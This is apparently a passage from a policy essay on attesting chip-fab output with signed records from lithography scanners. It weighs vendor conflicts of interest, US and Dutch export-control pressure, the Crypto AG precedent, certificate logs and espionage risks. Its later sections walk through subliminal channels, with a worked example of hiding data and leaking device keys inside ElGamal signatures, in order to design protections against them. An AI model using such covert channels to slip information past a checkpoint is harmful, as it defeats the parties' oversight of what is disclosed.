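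ASML's count came from its own inventory. Signed replies from the machines would have been better evidence. If each of the 314 scanners in use had held a certified device key, the Commerce Department could have sent each one a fresh random number and counted the valid replies. But a reply would not have shown where the scanner was, because a computer elsewhere could have relayed it. The 26 decommissioned machines would probably not have replied, and a machine assembled from unregistered parts would not have been on the list.

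The officials doubted ASML's good faith as well as the accuracy of its inventory. Anyone who doubts its good faith should also distrust its certificates, because a vendor acting in bad faith could hide a missing scanner by certifying a key on an ordinary computer, which would then answer in the scanner's place.

The claim about lost connections has a similar weakness. It may well be true, and it would make moving a machine secretly much harder. But the alarm goes to ASML, and other governments benefit only if ASML passes on every alarm, including the embarrassing ones. An agreement could require the scanner to send its regular signals to several governments at the same time, so that each would notice if the signals stopped. The governments would still have to find out whether the cause was smuggling or a network fault.

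The dispute was about the location of machines and components. Nobody asked ASML how many wafers a scanner had exposed, and the company offered no signed exposure records. Its claim about location also had support that did not depend on its honesty, because a 180-tonne machine that needs constant servicing is hard to hide. A claim that scanner SN-0417 made 57,600 exposures in April rather than 102,240 has no such support. ASML's statement also covered only EUV machines, whereas its scanners in China are DUV machines. If ASML could not convince an allied government about where its machines were, it would probably struggle to convince a rival government about how many exposures they had made.

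ASML's answer may still have been true. An honest vendor with perfect records could have met the same disbelief, because Washington could have behaved as it did with strong secret evidence or with almost none. It may also have had motives other than verification. The Economist reports that some European officials and executives suspect the administration of pressing ASML and related companies to move more of their business to the United States.

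### Checking one's own customers

The vendor's customers include the fabs being inspected, and Chinese fabs are large customers. According to Tom's Hardware, China accounted for 23 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. Those sales totaled about 8.4 billion euros, so China's share was roughly 1.9 billion. China's share was 42 percent a year earlier, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

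Annual figures are less consistent. Zhang reports that China accounted for 29.1 percent of net sales in 2025 and is expected to account for about 20 percent in 2026, while IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts the 2025 share at 33 percent. The higher figure may exclude servicing. Tom's Hardware applies the 20 percent to all of ASML's expected revenue and gets 8.8 to 9 billion euros for 2026. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) applies it only to machine sales, which would give a smaller sum. Either way, ASML's revenue from China is several billion euros a year.

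This affects how far one should trust the vendor on different questions. During the EUV dispute, TechCrunch argued that ASML had little commercial reason to risk its export licence for one Chinese customer, according to Feedbagel's summary, *US officials claim ASML's advanced chip tool may be in China*. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter for 4.1 billion euros, or about 240 million each. One machine therefore brings in roughly half a percent of its expected revenue for the year, so smuggling one would put the whole company at risk for very little gain.

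The incentives are different for exposure records. A vendor that reported a large Chinese customer for exceeding its limit could lose that customer's future orders and service contracts, and perhaps those of other Chinese fabs. The vendor could protect this business simply by accepting a doubtful explanation for a replaced signing unit, or by taking three months to investigate a gap in the records. It would be difficult to prove afterwards that anyone had acted dishonestly.

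ASML has pursued sales in China as far as the rules allowed. Jacobs reports US frustration that the company accelerated shipments of some DUV machines before tighter rules took effect. That was reasonable for a business, but it is also why a government might not want ASML to be its only source of evidence.

ASML could now absorb some lost Chinese orders fairly easily. It expects demand for its machines to exceed what it can build in 2027 and 2028, so it could sell a scanner intended for Shanghai elsewhere. Service contracts are harder to replace because they cover machines already installed. IO+ counts more than 300 ASML systems in China and quotes the company's chief financial officer as warning that a full servicing ban there could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent. An agreement meant to last for decades also can't rely on the current shortage of scanners.

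The conflict of interest can also hurt an honest fab. A vendor with the certification key could delay a certificate for a customer that bought spare parts from someone else. Printer makers have used firmware updates to block other companies' ink. ASML has also just finished negotiating higher prices with its main customers, based on the value of its machines to them. Independent exposure counts would help it in the next round of negotiations.

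An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can happen when inspected companies pay their inspectors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were often above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution.

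An agreement could copy part of this by paying for attestation from a common fund and sending independent engineers to repeat a sample of the vendor's checks. It could not assign vendors at random, since only ASML fully understands an ASML scanner. The attestation fee would also be worth less to the vendor than selling the machines. The repeated checks are therefore more useful than the common fund, and they require giving someone other than the vendor access to the fab.

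### Several vendors, several systems

A fab may use ASML scanners for its finest layers and Nikon or Canon machines for coarser ones. If each vendor designs its own attestation, a verifier must handle at least three sets of certificates, record formats and firmware lists. The verifier would also need a common definition of "one exposure", because vendors might differ on whether to count test wafers and repeated exposures. Chinese vendors would add more systems, which the host could control.

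Separate systems can help catch a false record. Suppose a production line uses ASML scanners for 20 layers of each wafer and Nikon scanners for 10. If the ASML machines report 57,600 exposures in April and the Nikon machines report 51,120, the records conflict, because 51,120 Nikon exposures imply about 102,240 ASML exposures. To hide the excess, the host would need accomplices at both companies. Real fabs run several products at once, each with its own mix of layers, so the comparison would be much rougher, but it could still reveal an excess this large.

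A careless or dishonest vendor could undermine the others. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the keys of websites, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Browsers accepted them because any recognised certifier could vouch for any website. An agreement could limit such damage by making each vendor's certificates valid only for its own serial numbers. Competition is harder to manage, because if fabs can choose between vendors, some may prefer the one with the least demanding attestation, unless an outside laboratory holds all vendors to the same standard.

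After the DigiNotar break-in, browser makers removed the company from their lists of trusted certifiers, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Governments could not treat ASML that way, because its market share is so large that rejecting its certificates would leave them with almost no signed records from the fabs that matter most. Governments would therefore be under strong pressure to keep accepting ASML's signatures even after a serious breach.

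Less is public about how the Japanese companies monitor their machines. Canon's Lithography Plus platform, launched in 2022, collects operating data from its lithography machines to help detect faults and shorten repairs. Nikon appears to have said less, and neither company seems to have claimed, as ASML has for EUV, that it would notice if any of its machines lost connection. Negotiators would have to ask both companies what their older DUV scanners can record and whether they have room for a signing unit.

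An exposure record common to all the vendors could borrow its definitions from SECS/GEM, a set of standards from the industry association SEMI. Chip-making machines commonly use SECS/GEM to report events such as the start of a job or the completion of a wafer. But these messages go unsigned to the fab's own computer, so each vendor would still have to build signing into the scanner itself.

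## Pressure on vendors from their own and allied governments

A fab operator might trust ASML's engineers completely and still worry about what a government could make them do. This worry assumes that vendors obey the law of their home state, and that the United States can pressure foreign vendors through the parts they buy, the markets they sell to and their governments' alliances. If both assumptions hold, a key held by a Dutch or Japanese company may serve the aims of the Dutch, Japanese or US government. China has the most reason to worry, because under an agreement in which it and the United States checked each other, it would depend on certificates from a company that its main rival could pressure.

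Governments have repeatedly stopped these vendors from selling machines, but the best evidence on whether they could make a vendor sign a false record comes from other industries.

### Dutch and Japanese controls

Governments usually apply this pressure through export licences. A company needs its government's permission to ship a listed machine, and the government can refuse or let the application lapse. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, the Dutch government stopped licensing EUV scanners for China in 2019. American persuasion seems to have played a large part. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan opinion piece, recounts that one EUV machine bound for China contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale, so Mike Pompeo, then a member of the US cabinet, took the matter to the Dutch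 prime minister. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, the licence lapsed, and the machine never shipped.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment without waiting for its allies. CSIS calls this a gamble, because Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken the business American companies lost. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to impose restrictions too. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for its more advanced immersion scanners in September. A year later the Dutch added two older immersion models, for which the United States had been requiring its own licence.

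The vendors appear to have complied each time, so the premise about home-state law looks sound. But the controls were slow and left a lot out. The American Enterprise Institute complains that Chinese firms had about two years to stockpile machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* puts China's share of ASML's equipment sales at about 15 percent in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024.

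CSIS also mentions that the Dutch government may never publish some policy changes, such as a move from judging applications case by case to presuming refusal. A fab that had waited months for a replacement signing unit might not be able to tell whether the delay was due to paperwork or a policy change.

Licensing only lets a government refuse permission. In 2025 the Dutch government used a stronger power against Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September the economics minister invoked a 1952 law that let him block or reverse the company's decisions. He cited serious failings in its management and a risk that production and know-how would leave Europe. Within days, a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. Court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that the company would probably need a new chief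 executive to escape American restrictions. The Dutch government denied that it had acted under US pressure.

China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The Netherlands can therefore intervene in a chip company's decisions very quickly, but China was able to do economic damage in response. The order let the minister veto decisions but not dictate what Nexperia's staff should write or sign.

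### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

American export law applies to American goods even after they leave the country, and to foreign products that contain enough controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule also lets the United States control an item made abroad if the item is a direct product of American technology or software, or if the plant that made it depends on such technology. The United States applied the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and has since extended it to chip-making equipment. Omroep Brabant's Dutch explainer *Wat is de Match Act* points out that Dutch law stays in force but a Dutch company also needs to satisfy American law, so permission from the Dutch government may not be enough.

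ASML would find it hard to avoid the rule. In California, its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for its scanners. ASML also employs many Americans, and US law applies to them personally. In October 2022, days after the new US controls appeared, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China until it had worked out what the rules allowed.

A company might follow American rules even if its own government told it not to. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union updated a regulation that forbids European companies to comply with them. Total, Siemens and Maersk withdrew from Iran or wound down their business there anyway, since they had more to lose in the United States. ASML's incentives are less one-sided because China is a much bigger customer for it than Iran was for those companies. China also has its own blocking rules, and IO+ notes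 that ASML could face legal risks under them if it stopped servicing machines in China. The premise that vendors obey their home state is therefore too narrow, because a vendor has to consider the law of every state where it has staff, customers or suppliers, including the host state.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, now before the US Congress, would put more of this pressure into law. It would give allies that make chip equipment a deadline to match American controls. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The Senate's *MATCH Act* (2026) and the House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) differ on several terms.

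| Term | Senate bill | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Immersion DUV scanners | Names all of them | Covers equipment by export-control category |
| Sales to China | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| Servicing at listed Chinese fabs | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence |

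The often-mentioned ban on immersion DUV sales is thus a licence requirement, and officials would normally refuse applications. Both texts exempt existing fabs in China owned by companies based outside China.

Both texts of the bill cover foreign products with any controlled American content, and products containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. That would include Nikon and Canon scanners and probably almost any modern machine. A signing unit is itself a chip, so a vendor could not avoid the law by designing one without American parts.

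Both texts also define servicing to include remote work, testing, diagnosis, and updates to software or firmware. Replacing a signing unit or updating its firmware would almost certainly count as servicing, and neither definition exempts equipment that monitors an international agreement. The House text would have the US Commerce Department write directly to the heads of foreign equipment makers, setting out their obligations and the penalties for violating them.

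The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), by a vote of 36 to 8 according to Amuse on X. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. By then, negotiators had softened the rules on servicing so that companies would need American permission rather than face an outright ban. Congress had not yet passed the package in early December, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

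### How far the Dutch have resisted

The Dutch foreign ministry has called the bill's reach "unacceptable", according to IO+. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters, reports in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise". NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes ministers travelling to Washington in June for the second time in a short period. The European Union's trade commissioner also objected, saying controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

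*Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister who was lobbying against the bill in Washington also signed a declaration there joining Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains. He has since said that if the bill passes, his government will ask the US administration not to enforce it, according to Amuse on X. The Dutch government seems to want to stay close to the United States while limiting the cost. Its lobbying may have contributed to the softer servicing rule, though Eastland describes the rule only as a small win for equipment makers.

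Washington therefore got much of what it wanted in 2019, 2023 and 2024, usually after a delay, and met open resistance in 2026, when its demands became broader and more public. The Dutch would not necessarily resist every request in the same way. They are now defending billions of euros in sales, in public and under parliamentary scrutiny, whereas agreeing to a quiet request to copy some exposure records would cause them no immediate loss.

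The commercial motive is also a reason to refuse dishonest orders, because ASML could lose all its Chinese business if China discovered that the company had forged a record for Washington. The Dutch would probably refuse more firmly if they thought discovery was likely.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, is the best-known example of a vendor that served a foreign government. It sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries for diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported, citing a classified CIA history, that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and hidden their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

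American cryptographers supplied Crypto AG with designs that looked strong but that they could break, and only a few people at the company knew. In 1977 the chief executive dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after American codebreakers complained that they could no longer read Syria's messages. Frutiger had visited Damascus and apparently repaired the weakness there on his own initiative. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. Bühler knew nothing of the arrangement, but he talked publicly about his suspicions after his release. Some governments suspended their contracts, though Iran soon went back to buying.

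A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known of Crypto AG's foreign ownership since 1993. Swiss neutrality had been a selling point for the company's machines. Bart Jacobs, a Dutch computer scientist, described in 2020 how Dutch signals intelligence had exploited weaknesses in the machines as a member of a European alliance. The Dutch state has thus benefited from this sort of arrangement before, although with a foreign company.

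The Crypto AG case supports the fear that a government may use a vendor's key, but it is better evidence for spying than for forgery. Crypto AG's owners wanted to read messages, and they could do so without their targets noticing. A forged scanner record can accuse anyone only if it is made public, and the accused state will examine it closely. The nearest equivalent to the Crypto AG operation in a scanner would be a signing unit with a deliberately weak source of randomness. ASML is a listed company, so it would be harder to buy in secret, but the Crypto AG operation needed only a few people inside the company once it was running.

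### An order to forge a record

A government could order a vendor to forge records, either to frame a rival's fab or to hide overproduction by its own fabs or an ally's. As in the April forgeries, the certification key or the firmware key would be enough. A weak source of randomness or copies of the device keys would also work.

The US government has already tried to force a vendor to sign software. In February 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the iPhone of a dead gunman. The phone would run only software that Apple had signed, so the FBI wanted Apple to write and sign a version without the limit on passcode guesses. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case in March after the FBI got into the phone another way. No higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Apple had the money and public standing to fight, and the order was public, so a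 secret order to ASML might meet less resistance.

A public log of certificates makes a false certificate much harder to hide. After the DigiNotar break-in, engineers at Google designed a public logging system for website certificates, called Certificate Transparency, and since 2018 Chrome has required new website certificates to appear in public logs. Anyone can watch the logs for certificates issued in their name.

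The log computes a hash of each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. With 1,024 certificates, this takes ten rounds. Anyone who has the final hash can check that a particular certificate is in the log using ten other hashes, one for each round. If somebody removes or alters an old certificate, the final hash changes. The operator of the log could still show different versions to different governments, but the governments would notice as soon as they compared their final hashes.

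An agreement could make a scanner's certificate valid only after it had been in the log for a week. If a second certificate for scanner SN-0417 appeared, the host would have seven days to object and invite an inspector to test the machine. A host that was part of the plot would stay silent, but other governments watching the log could ask why the scanner needed a second key. A fab whose signing unit had failed would miss 168 hourly records during the wait, but certifying and logging spare units in advance would avoid most of that gap.

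Firmware needs a log too. Apple has published one since 2024 for the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, and a customer's device will send data only to a server whose software appears in the log. A similar rule for signing units would stop a vendor from secretly giving one fab a special version. But a log entry proves only that a version exists. The vendor would still have to let governments read the code so they could find a line that multiplies wafer counts by 0.56. Requiring several parties to approve certificates and firmware would add protection, since a government would then have to compel more than one of them.

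### An order to hand over data

A vendor could comply with a government order to hand over a fab's records as long as it can read them, which it can if they pass through its computers unencrypted. Outsiders would be very unlikely to detect the order, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged and the law may forbid the vendor to disclose the order. Companies with American ties can offer little assurance against this. In June 2025 the legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

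Public logs do not prevent copying. The available remedy is to keep readable records away from the vendor, for instance by having the scanner encrypt them for the governments entitled to see them. The vendor could still certify keys and approve firmware. However, it would also still receive the ordinary maintenance data that ASML's engineers use, which may reveal a good deal about how busy a fab is. A government could already demand that data without any attestation scheme.

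### Revocation and servicing as pressure

A government in a trade dispute might order a vendor to revoke the certificates of every scanner in a rival state, and the vendor would need only the power of revocation to comply. A revocation works only if verifiers know about it, so everyone would see it at once, but they might not know the reason for it. The vendor could claim, perhaps truthfully, to have found a security flaw.

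In March 2022 some Western certifiers stopped renewing website certificates for sanctioned Russian organisations. Russia's digital ministry responded by setting up its own certification authority, but the main Western browsers do not recognise it. A host state that lost its scanner certificates would probably do the same and offer records under its own authority, which would bring back host custody and its problems.

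An agreement could require the vendor to give evidence for each revocation and to leave earlier records valid unless that evidence covered them. If a certificate were disputed, verifiers could mark new records as doubtful for 30 days without rejecting them, while inspectors examined the unit and watched it create a new key. A thief with a stolen key could also use it during those 30 days, but the resulting records would already be marked as doubtful. An order *not* to revoke is harder to deal with. If an intelligence service stole a device key and told the vendor to keep quiet, other governments would see no sign of the theft. Replacing keys regularly would at least limit how long the stolen one remained useful.

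A vendor can stop servicing scanners without using any of the five powers, simply by not making service visits. Scanners depend heavily on these visits. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that DUV machines in China need specialised maintenance about every six months, and IO+ expects the yields of Chinese fabs to decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML. To block new firmware, the vendor would have to withhold approval, and it could block a replacement unit by refusing to certify it. A signing unit could fail much sooner than the scanner around it.

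Suppose that the unit in SN-0417 fails and an American licence for its replacement takes 90 days. At 142 wafers an hour, the scanner could make 306,720 exposures in that time with no signed records. Everyone would know that records were missing, but not who was responsible. An honest host would therefore appear to be hiding something, while a dishonest host could use the delay as an excuse.

A government might also want a vendor to disable the machines themselves. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The report relied on unnamed sources, and ASML and TSMC declined to comment. It covered only EUV machines, so it is weak evidence about the DUV scanners ASML has sold to China. If the report is accurate, ASML can send at least some scanners a command their owners would not want. A fab that feared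 such a command might disconnect its scanner from ASML's network, which could also cut off the scanner's signed records. The signing unit should therefore have its own connection, ideally one that can physically carry data only outwards.

Ending service altogether could also weaken the attestation. Hindustan Times quotes a pseudonymous lithography expert who thinks ASML's machines in China would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. Those former ASML staff might then maintain the signing units under the host's authority, with no one from ASML present.

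Sealed, certified spare units, stored near the fab and monitored by several governments, would allow a replacement without a new export licence, as long as the installation didn't require one. Under the MATCH Act as drafted, installation probably would require a licence if an American or a foreign vendor's engineer did the work. The United States and the vendor's home state would therefore have to grant a standing licence for work on signing units before the agreement took effect, and promise not to change or revoke it during trade disputes. A government could still break that promise, but it would have to do so openly.

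## The host's fear of espionage through attestation

A state could accept every safeguard against forged records and still refuse attestation because it fears espionage. The agreed records might reveal too much about its fabs. The signing unit might also send information nobody agreed to, or hide data inside valid signatures. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved or make them worse.

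### What a rival could learn from the records

A rival could use the hourly wafer counts in records like the example from scanner SN-0417 to work out how fast a machine runs, how often it stops and how long repairs take. If the United States barred ASML from servicing scanners in China, Washington could use the counts Beijing supplied to see how far output fell at each fab, and so how well the ban was working.

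Mask identifiers reveal the product mix, even if they are arbitrary codes. Suppose scanner SN-0417 used 32 masks in April and exposed 1,800 wafers with each, for a total of 57,600 wafer passes. If 20 of the masks entered use within a few weeks of each other and the other 12 had been in use for a year, a rival could infer that the scanner was making a new product with 20 layers and an older one with 12. If a phone maker then launched a new model in September, the rival could guess who the new chip was for. A real fab spreads each product over many scanners, but an agreement would probably collect records from all of them.

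The recorded doses would reveal something about the process. Engineers developing a new layer expose test wafers at a range of doses to find the best one. A few small batches with the dose rising in steps would show that development was under way, and the dose the fab settled on would hint at the resist it uses. But the records wouldn't include the mask pattern, anything about etching or deposition, or how many of the finished chips work. They would be much more useful to a competitor for planning against the fab than for copying its process.

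But the same details, above all the hourly counts and the mask identifiers, make the records useful for verification.

### China's questions about Nvidia's H20 chip

China has already raised fears of hidden functions with an American chip company. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export rules. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks", meaning hidden ways for outsiders to track the chips or turn them off. It cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for doing this was mature, and mentioned US lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. It did not cite any hidden function found in an H20.

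Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that such functions would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip whose keys the government could obtain and in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia contrasted hidden controls with optional software that customers know about and agree to.

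Kumar's *Nvidia's H20 chips under fire in China* reports that even after the denial, Chinese authorities urged companies in August to avoid the H20 in national security projects. A month later the regulator told Alibaba and other companies to cancel orders for a different Nvidia chip, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Kumar notes that the authorities were also promoting domestic chips, so it's hard to tell how much of this was fear of espionage and how much was industrial policy. A host state that wanted to leave an agreement could use the same accusation of espionage as an excuse.

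Later events have made the suspicion look less far-fetched. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres, and confirmed that it could show which country the chips were in. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company decided in late 2026 to make some cloud providers outside the United States use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department could audit their chips' locations. Customers know about this tool, so it doesn't contradict the earlier denial.

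The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and notify the government of suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, says Nvidia privately told him it could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. The bill would only locate chips, but Foster plans a stricter one that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online. A host that accepted a foreign signing unit would likewise have to consider what a later law or firmware update might add to it.

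### Opening the signing unit

Nvidia could do little more than deny the charge, because nobody can easily show that a processor with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. A signing unit can be far simpler, and the host could take some apart. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the same suspicion among the designers of sensors for a nuclear test ban. The designers considered having one side build several devices and the other dismantle a sample.

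Suppose a vendor delivers 20 signing units, and the host opens ten at random and installs the rest. If five of the 20 contain a hidden transmitter, the chance that the host opens none of those five is about 1.6 percent. If only one contains a transmitter, the chance of missing it is 50 percent. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale espionage but might miss a single altered unit. The host could make such a unit less useful for spying by assigning units to fabs at random. An engineer is also more likely to notice an added antenna than a few altered lines of code.

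The vendor has the opposite fear, that hosts or inspectors will learn its designs. ABI Research reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, accused China of stealing ASML's intellectual property through cyber espionage. China's foreign ministry and Huawei rejected the accusation, which remains a political charge and would not hold up in law. Still, ASML would hardly want Chinese engineers to study its scanners' control software to establish where a wafer count comes from. Even the finished records could help its competitors by showing how fast each ASML model really runs and how often it breaks down.

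A separate signing unit with a published design would ease both fears. The scanner would pass it only the few figures in the record, through a connection that the host could monitor. The host could examine the whole unit without seeing the scanner's control software. The vendor would still have to let someone examine the part of that software that counts wafers, but not the parts that steer the light or align the layers. Every record includes a hash of the software, which reveals nothing useful about the code.

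### Counting missiles without revealing where they are

A record from a unit with no transmitter can look honest and still carry a secret message hidden in its signature. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, discovered this while studying an arms-control scheme. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes how, in 1978, the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify the number of Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the plan was to move 100 missiles around the field at random, on giant trucks that looked the same whether loaded or not, so a Soviet first strike would have had to destroy all 1,000 silos.

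ScienceBlogs describes the proposed equipment. Each silo would have a sealed box with sensors, a transmitter and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. When Moscow sent a query, the box would answer "missile" or "no missile" and add a code that the Soviets could check but the Americans could not forge. More than 100 "missile" answers would prove a violation. The messages would pass through an American monitoring facility, where the Americans could make sure that each contained only this one bit.

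Experts had already approved the scheme when it reached Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware. Simmons noticed that the Soviet module could hide extra information in the code. Ten extra bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, which would have been enough to identify a silo. The Soviets could then have aimed at the 100 that mattered. The US National Security Agency thought his method would work in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never adopted the scheme, apparently because of its cost.

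Parts of the story are uncertain because Simmons wrote his account about 20 years later, and a ScienceBlogs reader suspects he confused the Minuteman with the MX, a later missile. But anyone can verify the hidden channel by reproducing it with small numbers.

### A number hidden in a signature

In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) built such a channel into a signature scheme that Taher ElGamal had just proposed. The signer needs a fresh, secret random number for each signature, and Simmons replaced that number with a message. In the example below, "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23.

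1. Everyone knows the prime number 23 and the base 5. The signing unit's device key is 7, and its public key is 5⁷ mod 23 = 17.
2. The record is also 17, by coincidence, and the number to hide is 3.
3. The first part of the signature is 5³ mod 23 = 10.
4. The second part is the number *s* that satisfies 17 = 7 × 10 + 3 × *s* (mod 22). The answer is 19, because 70 + 57 = 127, which leaves 17 after division by 22.
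5. The unit sends the record 17 with the signature (10, 19).

To check the signature, a verifier raises the base to the power of the record, and compares the result with a product of the public key and the signature's first part:

5¹⁷ = 17¹⁰ × 10¹⁹ (mod 23)

The left side leaves a remainder of 15. On the right side, 17¹⁰ leaves 4 and 10¹⁹ leaves 21, and their product, 84, also leaves 15. The signature is valid, and it looks like any other because an honest unit could have picked 3 at random.

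A reader who knows the device key can recover the hidden number. Subtracting 7 × 10 from 17 gives −53, or 13 (mod 22). The hidden number must also give 13 (mod 22) when multiplied by 19, so it is 3, since 3 × 19 = 57, which leaves 13 when divided by 22. Without the device key, a reader would have to find the power of 5 that gives 10 (mod 23). This is easy with such a small prime but impractical with the very large primes in real use.

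Simmons points out that the hidden message can be as long as the open one. In a modern scheme of this type with 256-bit numbers, 720 hourly records could hide up to 184,320 bits a month, or about 23 kilobytes. That is enough for roughly ten pages of text about whatever the unit has observed in the fab.

But the reader of this channel needs a copy of the device key, and anyone with a copy can also forge signatures. A reader who knew that the key was 7 could sign the record 5 with (10, 15), and the signature would pass the same test. A government that used the channel would therefore damage its own evidence, because a host that discovered the copy could disown every record the scanner had ever signed, including those that proved a violation. Some governments might accept that risk. The owners of Crypto AG, for example, wanted intelligence and had no need of evidence.

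Simmons wondered whether a channel of this capacity could exist without compromising the key. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, describes one in ElGamal's scheme that gives away only part of the key. The weakness comes from the factors of the prime minus one. Here that number is 22, or 2 × 11, and anyone can calculate from the public key, 17, that 17¹¹ mod 23 is 22, so the device key must be odd. A badly chosen large prime exposes much more of the key, and the unit can hide as many bits in each signature as there are exposed bits of the key.

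Using 2 as the base instead of 5 would close this channel, because the powers of 2 (mod 23) return to 1 after 11 steps, and 11 is prime. The powers of 5 return to 1 after 22 steps, and 22 has smaller factors. The US government's Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) uses a base of the same kind as 2. Critics had suspected the government of designing the DSA to carry as much hidden data as possible, but Anderson and colleagues concluded that it carried less than ElGamal's original scheme.

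### Retrying until the right bits appear

A slower channel works without a shared key. The unit tries random numbers until the signature contains the bits it has to convey. Suppose the first part of the signature should end in the bits 11. Trying 1, 3, 5 and 7 gives 5, 10, 20 and 17, none of which ends in 11 in binary. The next try, 9, gives 11, which is 1011 in binary. The unit completes the signature as (11, 8), and anyone who knows where to look can read the two bits. If the unit first scrambles the bits with a code it shares with the reader, they look random to the host.

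Each additional hidden bit doubles the work. Anderson and colleagues calculate that hiding 10 bits takes about a thousand tries, and 20 bits would take about a million. The signing unit has an hour between records, and it can start searching before the next record arrives because the first part of the signature doesn't depend on the record. The host therefore could not detect the search by timing the signatures.

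At ten bits per record, a month of hourly records would carry 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes. This is too little for much industrial espionage, but device keys in many modern schemes are only 256 bits long, so 26 records could carry one. A foreign intelligence service could obtain the key in just over a day, even though it never officially left the unit. The service could then forge records and read the faster channel too.

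Only someone who controls the unit's design or firmware can set up these channels. Holding the certification key isn't enough, because a certificate doesn't change what the unit signs. A host worried about espionage therefore has much more reason to object to a foreign party holding the firmware key than to one holding the certification key.

### Letting the host read the records first

The simplest protection against extra data is to leave records unencrypted until the host has read them. Simmons describes this arrangement for nuclear test-ban monitoring. The host can check each message before forwarding it, and forwards it only if it contains only what the parties agreed to share. With a shared secret key, the host could forge messages, so it could be given the key only after each message had been sent, which would be too late to stop a leak. With public-key signatures, the host can check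 every record before release but can't alter it without detection.

Encrypting the records inside the scanner would protect them from the vendor but would also prevent the host from reading them. The unit could instead send a readable, signed record to a computer owned by the host, which would check it and encrypt it for the governments entitled to see it. The unit's outward-only connection should also end at this computer. Such a connection blocks foreign commands, but without a checkpoint it would be an easy way to send secrets out. The host could use its access to withhold records, so it would still need a deadline of an hour or two to forward them.

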